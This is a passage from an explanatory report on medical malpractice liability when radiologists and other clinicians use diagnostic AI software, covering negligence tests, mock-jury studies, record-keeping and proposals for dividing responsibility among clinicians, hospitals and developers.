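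That can be bad for patients, because the scheme gives doctors little reason to act on software that is better than current practice. If the software correctly recognises the patch as harmless and the radiologist still reports a possible bleed, the patient misses a useful drug but has no claim.

The scheme is a prediction, as Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022) point out in *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability*, and courts have yet to test it. It would change if following the software became standard care. A radiologist who followed a wrong "no bleed" result might then have a defence, and one who overrode a correct result might not. The older practice would probably remain legally safe for some time, because many American courts accept what a "respectable minority" of doctors do.

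### When either choice was acceptable

The table assumes that only one reading of the scan met the standard of care, which is often untrue in a borderline case. If competent radiologists would disagree about the patch, as the Polish pathologists did about thyroid smears, reporting it and dismissing it may both be reasonable. In principle, the radiologist should then not be liable in any of the eight cases.

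A court hears the case after the outcome is known. Suppose 5% of such patches are bleeds, and radiologists dismiss 100 of them. Ninety-five patients receive a drug that may help them, and five come to harm. Only those five have a reason to sue, so in every such case that reaches court, the patch turned out to be a bleed.

Hindsight also makes the patch look clearer than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, "it is not easy to convince them" that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

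A software flag differs from hindsight because the radiologist had it at the time. It is evidence that something might be wrong, but its strength depends on what share of flags are false. In the GEMINI study, more than 99% of the flags that senior readers reviewed led to no cancer diagnosis. A reader who dismissed one of these flags was very probably right, but a lawsuit would almost certainly concern one of the few cases where the patient had cancer.

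A doctor can sometimes argue that a mistake was a reasonable error of judgement. A New York appeal court limited this defence in a case that did not involve AI, summarised in NY Daily Record's *Burns v. Sobieraj* (2026). The patient's side said that a doctor who reviewed a series of lung X-rays had failed to identify an abnormality as possible cancer. The judge instructed the jury on errors of judgement, and the jury found no negligence. The appeal court reversed the decision because there was no evidence that the doctor had chosen between medically acceptable alternatives.

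The same reasoning would distinguish a radiologist who never noticed the bright patch from one who saw it, considered whether it was blood or calcium, and decided it was calcium. A court could call only the second radiologist's decision a judgement. A flag could help that radiologist's defence by showing that the patch had received attention, if there is a record of why they dismissed it.

### The English tests

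English courts start with *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). The patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because doctors had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor restrained him. Medical practice varied at the time, and the court did not find the defendants negligent. Under the resulting test, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

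Judging doctors only by whether other doctors support their practice could protect a bad practice simply because enough doctors follow it. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that the supporting opinion must also have a logical basis. The case concerned a child who died after doctors did not insert a breathing tube. The doctor won because the decision rested on a reasonable professional judgement. However, judges can now reject expert opinion that does not withstand scrutiny.

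A radiologist who dismissed the faint patch would therefore need experts to testify that they would have done the same and to explain why. Their explanation might fail if a quick repeat scan would have settled the matter. Berz notes that English courts have been willing to question a failure to use available diagnostic technology when even a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to use it.

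This reasoning is close to the decision threshold. An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed that a precaution is necessary when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm. If a missed bleed is 200 times as bad as the cost and delay of a repeat scan, the scan is worthwhile when the probability of a bleed is above 0.5%. Courts treat this as a guide to reasoning and seldom put numbers into it. A clinician who does not know how often the software is wrong also has no reliable value for P.

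The tests do not fully cover decisions that depend on values. English law separately requires doctors to tell patients about the alternatives and about risks a reasonable person would consider significant. A doctor who stops a patient's anticoagulant on software's advice may have made a choice many colleagues would support. The doctor could still be negligent for not mentioning the risk of another clot if the patient, once told, would have stayed on the drug and avoided one. If the software is known to be less accurate for patients like this one, that may also be a significant risk.

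### Whether better software creates a duty to follow it

Berz argues that software's higher average accuracy is not enough to create a legal duty to use or follow it. On this view, if software reads brain scans correctly 95% of the time and the average radiologist 90%, that difference alone does not oblige a radiologist to use the software or accept its reading, even though overriding it may seem careless.

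Her main reason is that negligence concerns a particular decision about a particular patient. Software that beats the average radiologist may not beat the radiologist in question, and its accuracy may fall from 95% to 80% in patients who have had brain surgery. A rule that made doctors follow whichever performs better on average could improve care overall while making it worse for a minority of patients whom the developers' data barely covered. Clinicians seldom have the information to tell whether their patient belongs to such a group.

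On her account, a duty can arise when several conditions hold together:

- A regulator has approved the software for this use.
- A body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the National Health Service in England, has endorsed it.
- The clinician knows what data it was built on and where it performs poorly.
- The clinician can understand, in medical terms, why it gave this result.

A clinician who then departs from the advice has to explain why. A good explanation would be that the patient fell outside the software's intended use, or that evidence showed the software gave biased results for similar patients, but general unease about computers would not be enough.

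The same conditions help a clinician who follows advice that turns out to be wrong. In Berz's example, endorsed software fails to flag a brain tumour and the doctor stops investigating. Relying on the software would ordinarily be reasonable, but it could be negligent if the software had never been validated for such patients, if other test results pointed to a tumour, or if the doctor ignored a warning in the instructions. When a mistake could be fatal and the software gives no discernible reason for its result, the doctor may need to check the result by conventional means.

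Berz's requirement for an explanation is the most doubtful part of her argument. In the X-ray experiment with radiographers and students, participants saw a heat map of what had influenced the software, but the software's feedback still did not help them when it was wrong. A good record on similar local patients may be a better reason to trust a result than a plausible heat map. Berz accepts that doctors rely on drug trials without knowing every detail of them. She objects that the evidence for medical software is usually weaker, but that objection will apply less to any product that succeeds in trials as large as MASAI.

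Others think the law could eventually fault clinicians for not using software. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told MDedge that software could become part of the standard of care for finding pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. A doctor who missed a clot without using it might then be at legal risk, though Jha said medicine had not reached that stage. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) warns that courts could eventually consider it harmful not to adopt a new tool. The Tübingen essay goes further, arguing on ethical grounds against ignoring demonstrably better software.

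These views are easier to reconcile if a duty to use software is separate from a duty to obey it. Jha's example concerns a doctor who never ran the software. A hospital could reasonably require radiologists to run it on every suspected clot and still let them reject its result for a good reason. Berz accepts that the ordinary *Bolam* test would make departures from a product harder to defend once most competent doctors rely on it. The two differ mainly on how much evidence has to exist before that happens.

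### What courts have decided

Very few court decisions bear on this question. Neel Guha and Michelle Mello, who wrote the Stanford brief, reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth studying on physical injuries from AI or other software, including some from outside healthcare. The claims generally concerned faulty software for managing care or resources, doctors' use of software in making decisions, and faulty software inside medical devices.

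As of 2024, no American court had directly decided how software advice changes the standard of care. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still gave the shortage of real cases as their reason for using simulated ones. Bettelheim and Owens's *Docs' AI risk*, a November 2026 news report about doctors who overrule AI, also drew on mock juries.

Settlements keep many disputes out of the public record, and those that reach court can take years. According to Stanford HAI, a patient who sues a doctor must show that it was unreasonable to follow or reject the software's prediction. This is hard to prove when the software's workings are hidden and its accuracy varies between groups of patients. A hospital's lawyers therefore have to rely on general negligence law and on experiments.

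### How mock jurors judged the eight-way scheme

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how the public would judge cases like those in the American scheme. In March 2020, the researchers recruited 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from about 1,350 who passed their checks. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted software about a drug dose. The software recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor followed or overrode it. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

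Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with new groups in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because court-appointed medical experts have so much influence there. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean a more reasonable decision.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
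|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to a doctor who gave the high dose when the software advised the standard one. That fits the legal scheme, because this doctor harmed the patient with an unusual treatment. But the scheme is just as severe on a doctor who gives the high dose on the software's advice, and most groups judged that doctor less harshly. In 2020, US adults rated the doctor who followed the advice 1.2 points higher than the one who overrode it.

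In 2023, the software's backing made a difference of only 0.4 points to US adults' ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their results as a successful replication, and the pattern is similar, but the effect was about a third as large as in the original study. Among German adults the difference was just 0.07 points, while German doctors rated the decision 0.8 points higher if the software had recommended it. Only 248 doctors took part, all from four university hospitals, so they may not represent the experts whom courts appoint.

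A real trial could produce a different result, because the participants judged alone, without expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors. An American judge can also end a case before it reaches a jury if the doctor clearly followed standard care. Doctors who rejected the software's advice to give a high dose would often win at that stage, even though the US participants in 2020 gave them a fairly low rating.

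### When a radiologist misses what the software found

These experiments could not show whether having software at all makes a doctor's position worse, because software gave advice in every version. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere tested this in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 adults to judge radiologists in two invented lawsuits. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. In the other, the radiologist missed a chest abnormality that proved to be cancer, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

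Some participants heard nothing about software. Others learned either that the software had also missed the finding or that it had flagged the finding and the radiologist had disagreed. Two more groups received the same information and were also told how often the software was wrong.

In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants found against the radiologist when there was no software, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. The share rose to 72.9% when the software had flagged the bleed and was 50.0% when the software had also missed it. The increase of about 17 points is large, but the decrease of about 6 points could be due to chance. Participants also judged the radiologist in the cancer case more harshly for missing something the software had found.

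A radiologist could still face fewer adverse findings with software, because it should reduce the number of missed bleeds. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten bleeds and all ten patients would sue. If 56% of those cases went against the radiologist, the expected number of adverse findings would be 5.6. Now suppose software flags eight of the ten bleeds, and the radiologist accepts six flags and overrides two. Four bleeds are still missed. The two that were flagged each carry a 72.9% chance of an adverse finding and the two that weren't each carry a 50% chance, so the expected total is about 2.5. The radiologist would have to override seven of the eight correct flags before the software increased the total.

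Participants were more lenient when they were told how often the software was wrong. When the software had also missed the bleed, half of them found against the radiologist, but only a third did if they were told what share of its negative results were wrong. Participants who were told about errors were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with a flag. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people tend to imagine that AI "gets everything perfect".

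Jurors need to know what share of the software's flags are false alarms if the radiologist dismissed a flag, or what share of its all-clears are wrong if the radiologist accepted one. Overall accuracy doesn't give them either figure. A hospital that audits its software will have local figures for both, but the patient's lawyers could use the audit too, for example if it shows that the radiologist's overrides were usually mistaken.

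### Reading the scan before seeing the result

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's working method affected the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of the paper, describes how 282 people read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The software flagged the CT scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half the participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, while the rest were told that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

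With one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) with two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points, though with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be from 11 to 33. The 52.9% is close to the 56% from the earlier experiment without software, so an independent first reading may remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the software.

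The patient's outcome was the same in both versions. Jurors were therefore responding to the radiologist's apparent care, and the result does not show that two readings catch more bleeds. In the ear study, clinicians who had made a diagnosis before seeing the software's advice still made errors by following it. Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice also takes longer, and he leaves each practice to decide whether the legal protection is worth the time. The article adds that it is unknown whether two readings would help a radiologist when the software also misses the bleed.

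A hospital can use two readings selectively. A second reading of a stroke scan may take little time and could prevent a catastrophe. In a screening programme that adopted software to reduce reading, a second reading of every mammogram could use up much of the time saved, so the programme could reserve second readings for cases within the referral range.

### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or choosing treatments mainly to avoid a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's studies, expects software to encourage it because, for radiologists, "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then undergo extra scans and tests, with the anxiety these bring, he said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

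The threshold formula shows how this could happen. Suppose missing a bleed is 19 times as bad for patients as treating a harmless patch as a bleed. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit over missing a flagged bleed may add a personal loss of, say, 30 to that 19, which lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + 49), or 2%.

For a patient with a 3% chance of a bleed, the expected harm is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 if the radiologist dismisses the patch and 0.97 if they report it. The frightened radiologist reports it anyway, which could deny a stroke patient a drug that might prevent lasting disability. The patient would also have little chance of winning a claim, since reporting a possible bleed is easy to defend.

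Some of this pressure might help, because the radiologists in the CheXpert experiment gave the software's predictions too little weight. But a radiologist who is afraid of ignoring a correct flag is also more likely to follow a wrong one. The pressure is also mostly towards more tests, because mock jurors penalised radiologists heavily for rejecting a correct flag and gave them little or no credit for agreeing with a wrong all-clear.

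Fear of lawsuits is common. *Radiologist burnout* reports that over 52% of surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging named it as a source of stress. *AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) includes legal risk in a model of how a physician chooses between a standard cancer treatment and a dose five times as high. But there is no measurement from real hospitals of how many tests or withheld treatments result from fear of overriding software. A hospital could look for signs of this effect by checking whether clinicians accept more false alarms after a lawsuit, or after the hospital starts to store flags permanently.

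### What to record

A clinician's notes may decide whether a court sees an override as a considered judgement or an oversight. Berz recommends recording how the clinician reached the decision as well as the decision itself. For a borderline case, the record should include:

1. what the software showed, which version produced it and when it appeared;
2. what the clinician found, and whether that was before or after seeing the result;
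3. the reason for following or overriding the advice;
4. any further check, such as a repeat scan or a colleague's opinion;
5. what the clinician told the patient or the treating doctor about the remaining doubt.

The hospital's computers can automatically record the first item and the time of the clinician's first reading. A recorded time is more convincing than a clinician's later claim to have looked at the scan independently.

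Another clinician should be able to verify the reason. "Flag noted, disagree" shows that the radiologist saw the warning but not that there were grounds for rejecting it. A more useful note would record that the bright patch was unchanged from a scan two years earlier and was therefore probably calcium, not blood. Like Meehl's broken leg, this is a specific fact that the software may not have taken into account. The note also shows that the radiologist chose between two possible readings, a choice that was missing in the New York case.

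Clinicians should record their reasons for following the software's advice as well as for overriding it. A note that the software found no bleeding is stronger if it also records that the radiologist saw none and that the patient was within the software's intended use. If an examination or blood test suggested otherwise, the record should explain why the clinician still accepted the software's result.

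Missing records can count against a defendant. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an English case about noise at work, the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take noise measurements it was obliged to take. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a medical case, the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz expects judges to apply the same distinction to software. If a hospital deletes results it should have kept, a court could resolve the uncertainty in the patient's favour.

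Detailed notes on every case would take too long, and Rowland and colleagues point out that the reasoning behind a clinical decision can be hard to capture fully. Most routine overrides need only a short list of standard reasons. In GEMINI, for example, two reasons covered about four-fifths of the dismissed alarms. Clinicians can save longer notes for cases within the referral range and for decisions in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

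Hospitals also need to keep records long enough for a malpractice case, which can take years. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months once those duties apply. Some hospitals already store the software's findings permanently with the images. If they don't also store the radiologist's reason for rejecting a finding, a court will see that the software flagged something but not why the radiologist disagreed.

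## Dividing responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and developers

A clinician who reviews a referred case controls only the last part of the process. Before that, the developer has trained the software, and the hospital has bought it, chosen the referral range and decided how many cases a radiologist must read in an hour. Each should be responsible for what it controls and can know. So a radiologist should be responsible for referred cases but not for those the software clears alone. The law only partly follows this division, and a contract can shift the cost to a party that could not have prevented the harm.

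### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have generally set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for a harm. The person must have had control over what they did, and must have known, or been able to find out, what it was likely to cause. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that the factory mislabelled lacks knowledge. Not knowing does not excuse a nurse who failed to read a correct label, because the nurse could have found out what the drug was.

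A party can owe money or an explanation without being to blame. An employer may have to compensate a patient for an employee's mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong. A hospital may owe a family an explanation for a death that nobody could have prevented.

### Whether learning software leaves nobody responsible

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines undermine both conditions for responsibility. The maker of an ordinary machine can foresee how it will behave and is to blame for a bad design. A learning machine follows rules that no programmer wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that if it injures someone, it may be unjust to blame anyone, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons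 in *Killer Robots*. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself for an unlawful attack, and rejected all three.

Matthias's argument is persuasive for single results, because nobody at a hospital could have predicted that the software would give one particular woman with cancer a low score. But the hospital can know roughly how often this will happen. In the earlier example of a programme that screens 10,000 women, the software clears 7,000 and misses 7 of the 80 cancers. The hospital chose the referral range knowing roughly how many cancers the software would miss, and it could have sent more cases to radiologists. It therefore has enough control and knowledge to be responsible for the policy, much as a health ministry is responsible for recommending a vaccine with rare side effects. The policy may still be justified, for example if the whole programme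 finds more cancers than before, as happened in Córdoba.

Most medical software on sale also changes only when it is updated, rather than learning from each new patient. The developer can test each version before releasing it, and so has more control than Matthias assumes.

Responsibility is harder to divide when each party knows only part of what it would take to prevent the harm. Suppose a developer knows that its software misses more cancers in tomosynthesis examinations, and a hospital knows that it uses tomosynthesis for half its patients. If neither tells the other, neither sees the danger. Ignorance is a weak excuse for either of them, because each could have asked. A hospital can prevent this by making one named person responsible for asking the developer where the software performs poorly and comparing the answer with the hospital's patients and equipment.

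Some failures will still surprise everyone, just as some drugs have side effects that no reasonable trial would have found. Nobody is to blame for such failures, but the injured patient may need compensation.

### Whether the treating doctor can answer for everything

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines. In medicine, the simplest way to close the gap is to hold the treating doctor responsible, as the Bundesärztekammer does. Doctors have long acted on results from laboratory machines they could not build or repair. On this view, they accept responsibility for what follows when they choose to rely on a result.

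Holding the doctor responsible gives patients one person to question and gives doctors a reason to check the software. Its weakness is that doctors do not always have a choice. Sparrow considered a military version of the same argument. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will miss their target, so perhaps an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon accepts the risk that it will choose the wrong target. Sparrow thought holding the officer responsible became less fair as the weapon made more of the decision itself.

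A radiologist who has the images, the score, the earlier scans and enough time can fairly answer for the reading. But signing a list of 7,000 automatically cleared mammograms does not give a radiologist control over any of them. Doctors can also lack the information they need. If software recommends a drug based on an outdated laboratory result and does not display the date, the doctor may have no way of noticing that the result is old.

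### Blame for failures beyond the doctor's control

Holding the doctor responsible for everything can protect the parties who had more control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a person who takes the blame this way a "moral crumple zone". The term compares the person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person's taking the blame protects the technical system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The valve was stuck open, and the operators took much of the blame for misreading the situation.

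Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that the usual design reduces clinicians to checking the software's recommendation but leaves them legally accountable for the decision. They add that this could worsen the distress clinicians feel after harming a patient and leave them less opportunity to discuss what the patient wants.

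How often this happens is still unclear. The radiologists whom mock jurors judged more harshly had seen the scan and could have accepted the flag, and there are too few real verdicts to compare. Often, someone other than the clinician also pays the damages. In England, for example, an NHS trust normally pays for the negligence of the doctors it employs, although the professional regulator may still investigate the doctor. The evidence therefore supports the "liability sink" more as a description of how a service can go wrong than as an account of what courts usually do.

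### Who would pay

Under the main proposals, the clinician, the hospital, the developer or a shared fund would pay for a patient's injury. The proposals differ in what the patient has to prove and in who has an incentive to prevent future injuries.

| Who pays | What the patient usually has to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician or their insurer | A careless decision caused the harm | Does not fit cases the clinician never saw |
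| Hospital | An employee was careless, or the hospital chose, set up or staffed the service badly | The hospital may be unable to inspect the software |
| Developer, through product liability | The software was defective and caused the harm | A missed diagnosis does not by itself prove a defect |
| Shared fund | The injury is of a kind the fund covers | Gives nobody a strong reason to prevent injuries unless contributions depend on safety |

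Who pays compensation for missed cancers can affect how many examinations a hospital sends to radiologists. Suppose a hospital could have two radiologists read each of another 1,000 examinations a year, at $10 a reading, and that this would find one more cancer. The readings would cost $20,000. Suppose also that each missed cancer leads to an average of $100,000 in compensation, including the many cases in which nobody claims. If the hospital pays the compensation, it saves $80,000 by referring the extra examinations. If the developer or the radiologists pay it, the hospital saves $20,000 by leaving those examinations to the software. Making the developer pay all the compensation would therefore weaken the hospital's reason to choose a safe range, but the developer would have less reason to improve the software if the hospital paid it all.

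Paying injured patients from a shared fund avoids arguments about fault. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for many treatment injuries without proof of negligence and, in return, largely prevents patients from suing for compensation. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that AI strengthens the case for such schemes, because fault is hard to establish when software contributes to an injury.

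The Córdoba results suggest how much such a fund could pay. Automatic clearance saved 39,834 readings and missed 11 cancers that standard reading found. At $10 a reading, a levy that took the whole saving, about $398,000, would provide about $36,000 for each missed cancer. That might be enough to compensate a woman for a short delay, but it would be far too little for one whose cancer became incurable. The fund would also need a rule for which misses qualify, because radiologists miss cancers too. Paying only for cancers that standard reading would have found is fair in principle, but outside a trial nobody gives the automatically cleared exams a standard reading.

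### The American Medical Association's proposals

In October 2026 the AMA proposed a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients, with distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association argues physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and use is outside their control. In the framework, the AMA also opposes indemnity clauses that favour software vendors, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

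*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA went further and asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible if that use led to harmful errors.

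Nashville Medical News reports that an earlier AMA policy already requires anyone who mandates the use of AI to take on all applicable liability. The policy also requires developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability for misdiagnosis and system failure.

The proposals fit the two conditions of responsibility well in some cases. The AMA gives the example of a physician who may be unable to verify a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If the hospital also requires the physician to use the software, the physician lacks both knowledge and choice.

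The phrase "as intended" is harder to interpret. Instructions for medical software usually tell the doctor to check its results. If failing to check counts as unintended use, the protection covers little beyond what negligence law already excuses. Extending it to doctors who could easily have noticed the mistake would remove a reason to check. The AMA also insists that AI remain an assistive tool, and it can reconcile that position with the protection only by limiting the protection to errors that a reasonably careful doctor could not have detected.

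Doctors would benefit from cheaper insurance and fewer lawsuits, just as the other parties would benefit from shifting the cost away from themselves. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the software, because its hidden workings make flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and not to impose monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Together, these positions could leave nobody monitoring how the software performs after a hospital installs it.

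Patients need a defendant who can pay and a claim they can prove. Protecting doctors from liability would harm patients if their only remaining claim were against a small developer with no assets, which is why the AMA's insurance requirement matters. Even with insurance, proving that a program was defective usually takes more expert evidence than proving that a doctor misread a scan. A law that protects doctors would therefore have to make claims against developers and hospitals easier to prove, or patients would end up worse off.

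Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. But in a wrongful-death lawsuit in Alabama over a program that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports that AI is spreading faster than the law can adapt, so both kinds of result are likely for some time.

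### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes developers easier to sue. It expressly counts software as a product, whereas lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older software remains under the old rules, although a substantial update can bring it under the new ones.

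A patient suing the developer must prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A single missed cancer would rarely prove a defect, since no screening method finds every cancer. The patient would have a stronger case if the software missed 15% of cancers when its instructions gave a figure of 5%.

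Several rules help with the evidence:

- If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

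The developer can rebut these presumptions. It cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, and it owes the full amount even if a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm. It may then be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. A hospital that substantially modifies software can count as its manufacturer. Choosing a cut-off from the options in the instructions probably would not make the hospital a manufacturer, but retraining the software or using it for a new purpose might.

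Transpara's European certificate does not cover autonomous use, which matters to any programme that wants to copy the Córdoba trial. If such a programme missed a cancer, the developer could point to its warning, and the patient could ask why the hospital ignored it. The EU's medical device rules can also impose a manufacturer's duties on someone who changes a device's intended purpose.

The directive does not cover a hospital or doctor who uses sound software carelessly. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the software's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients therefore rely on national law, which sometimes helps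 them in similar ways. German law, for example, presumes fault when a patient suffers harm from a risk that the clinic could fully control. This presumption might apply if an IT error kept a patient's scan from reaching the software, as happened in GEMINI.

The EU's AI Act regulates safety and does not itself compensate patients. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties closely resemble the conditions for moral responsibility, and they require the developer and the hospital to create those conditions.

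Under the Act, the level of human oversight depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. Oversight could include monitoring and audits, and it does not require a doctor to confirm every result. The Act thus does not by itself rule out partially autonomous reading.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage. It postponed them to August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including most diagnostic software. In December 2025 the Commission proposed reducing the Act's direct effect on medical devices, so a hospital planning for 2028 should check the current text. Negligence law already applies, so hospitals have good reason to provide competent, properly supported reviewers now.

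### Federal rules in the United States

No federal statute in the United States specifies who pays when medical AI causes harm, and the question remains mostly a matter of state law. But federal rules affect how much checking is left to the doctor.

The FDA regulates AI that counts as a medical device, as the Minnesota Medical Association (2026) notes in its outline of current rules. A law of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

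1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Mammography software fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that uses a patient's records to suggest drugs may meet all four. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

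Software is exempt from FDA review partly because a professional can check its reasoning, as the fourth condition requires. The exemption therefore relies on doctors being able to make that check, and a doctor with twenty seconds for each recommendation may not be able to. The 2022 version of the guidance recognised that a professional making an urgent decision may not have time to review the software's reasoning. A hospital that buys an exempt product should therefore test whether its clinicians can follow the reasoning in the time available.

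FDA review does not settle who is liable. Under the Supreme Court decisions *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) and *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a manufacturer, but the more common clearance based on similarity to an existing device generally does not. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is now considering whether devices that use AI need a new framework.

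A federal rule under the Affordable Care Act requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA. Another federal rule requires developers of electronic health records to give users certain information about the AI in their products, but in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping much of this requirement. Losing that information could hurt doctors as well as patients. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* warns that physicians who rely on a tool without transparency from its developer will probably face a greater risk of liability.

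### An allocation for one screening service

Suppose the programme that screens 10,000 women a year wants to agree in advance who is responsible for what. Its software clears 7,000 women, and two radiologists read each of the other 3,000 mammograms. The table divides responsibility according to what each party controls and knows. This division would not bind a court, but everyone in the service would know what they have to do.

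| Matter | Who answers first | When someone else answers too |
|---|---|---|
| Referral range | Hospital | Developer, if it supplied misleading accuracy figures |
| Case cleared by software alone | Hospital for the policy, developer for a defect | A clinical lead who ignored warnings from an audit |
| Referred case | The radiologists who read it | Hospital, if it withheld earlier scans or other necessary information |
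| Too little review time | Hospital | A radiologist who could have asked for more time but did not |

The hospital's board should approve the referral range on the advice of a named clinical lead. The record should state the ratio of harms they used, the local calibration results and the number of cancers they expect the software to miss. Responsibility can shift as the hospital learns more. A hospital may reasonably rely on the manufacturer's figures while it collects its own, even if they turn out to be too optimistic. Once its own audit contradicts them, as the Johns Hopkins results did, the hospital can no longer blame the manufacturer for a range based on them. If a hospital skips a recommended recalibration in routine care, as the GEMINI hospital did for its study, and a patient comes to harm, the hospital is responsible for the decision to go ahead.

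No radiologist should sign the results for the 7,000 cleared women. The letter can say that software assessed the mammogram under the programme's rules and give a hospital contact for questions. The women should also know this before screening, so that those who want a radiologist to read their mammogram can ask whether the programme offers it.

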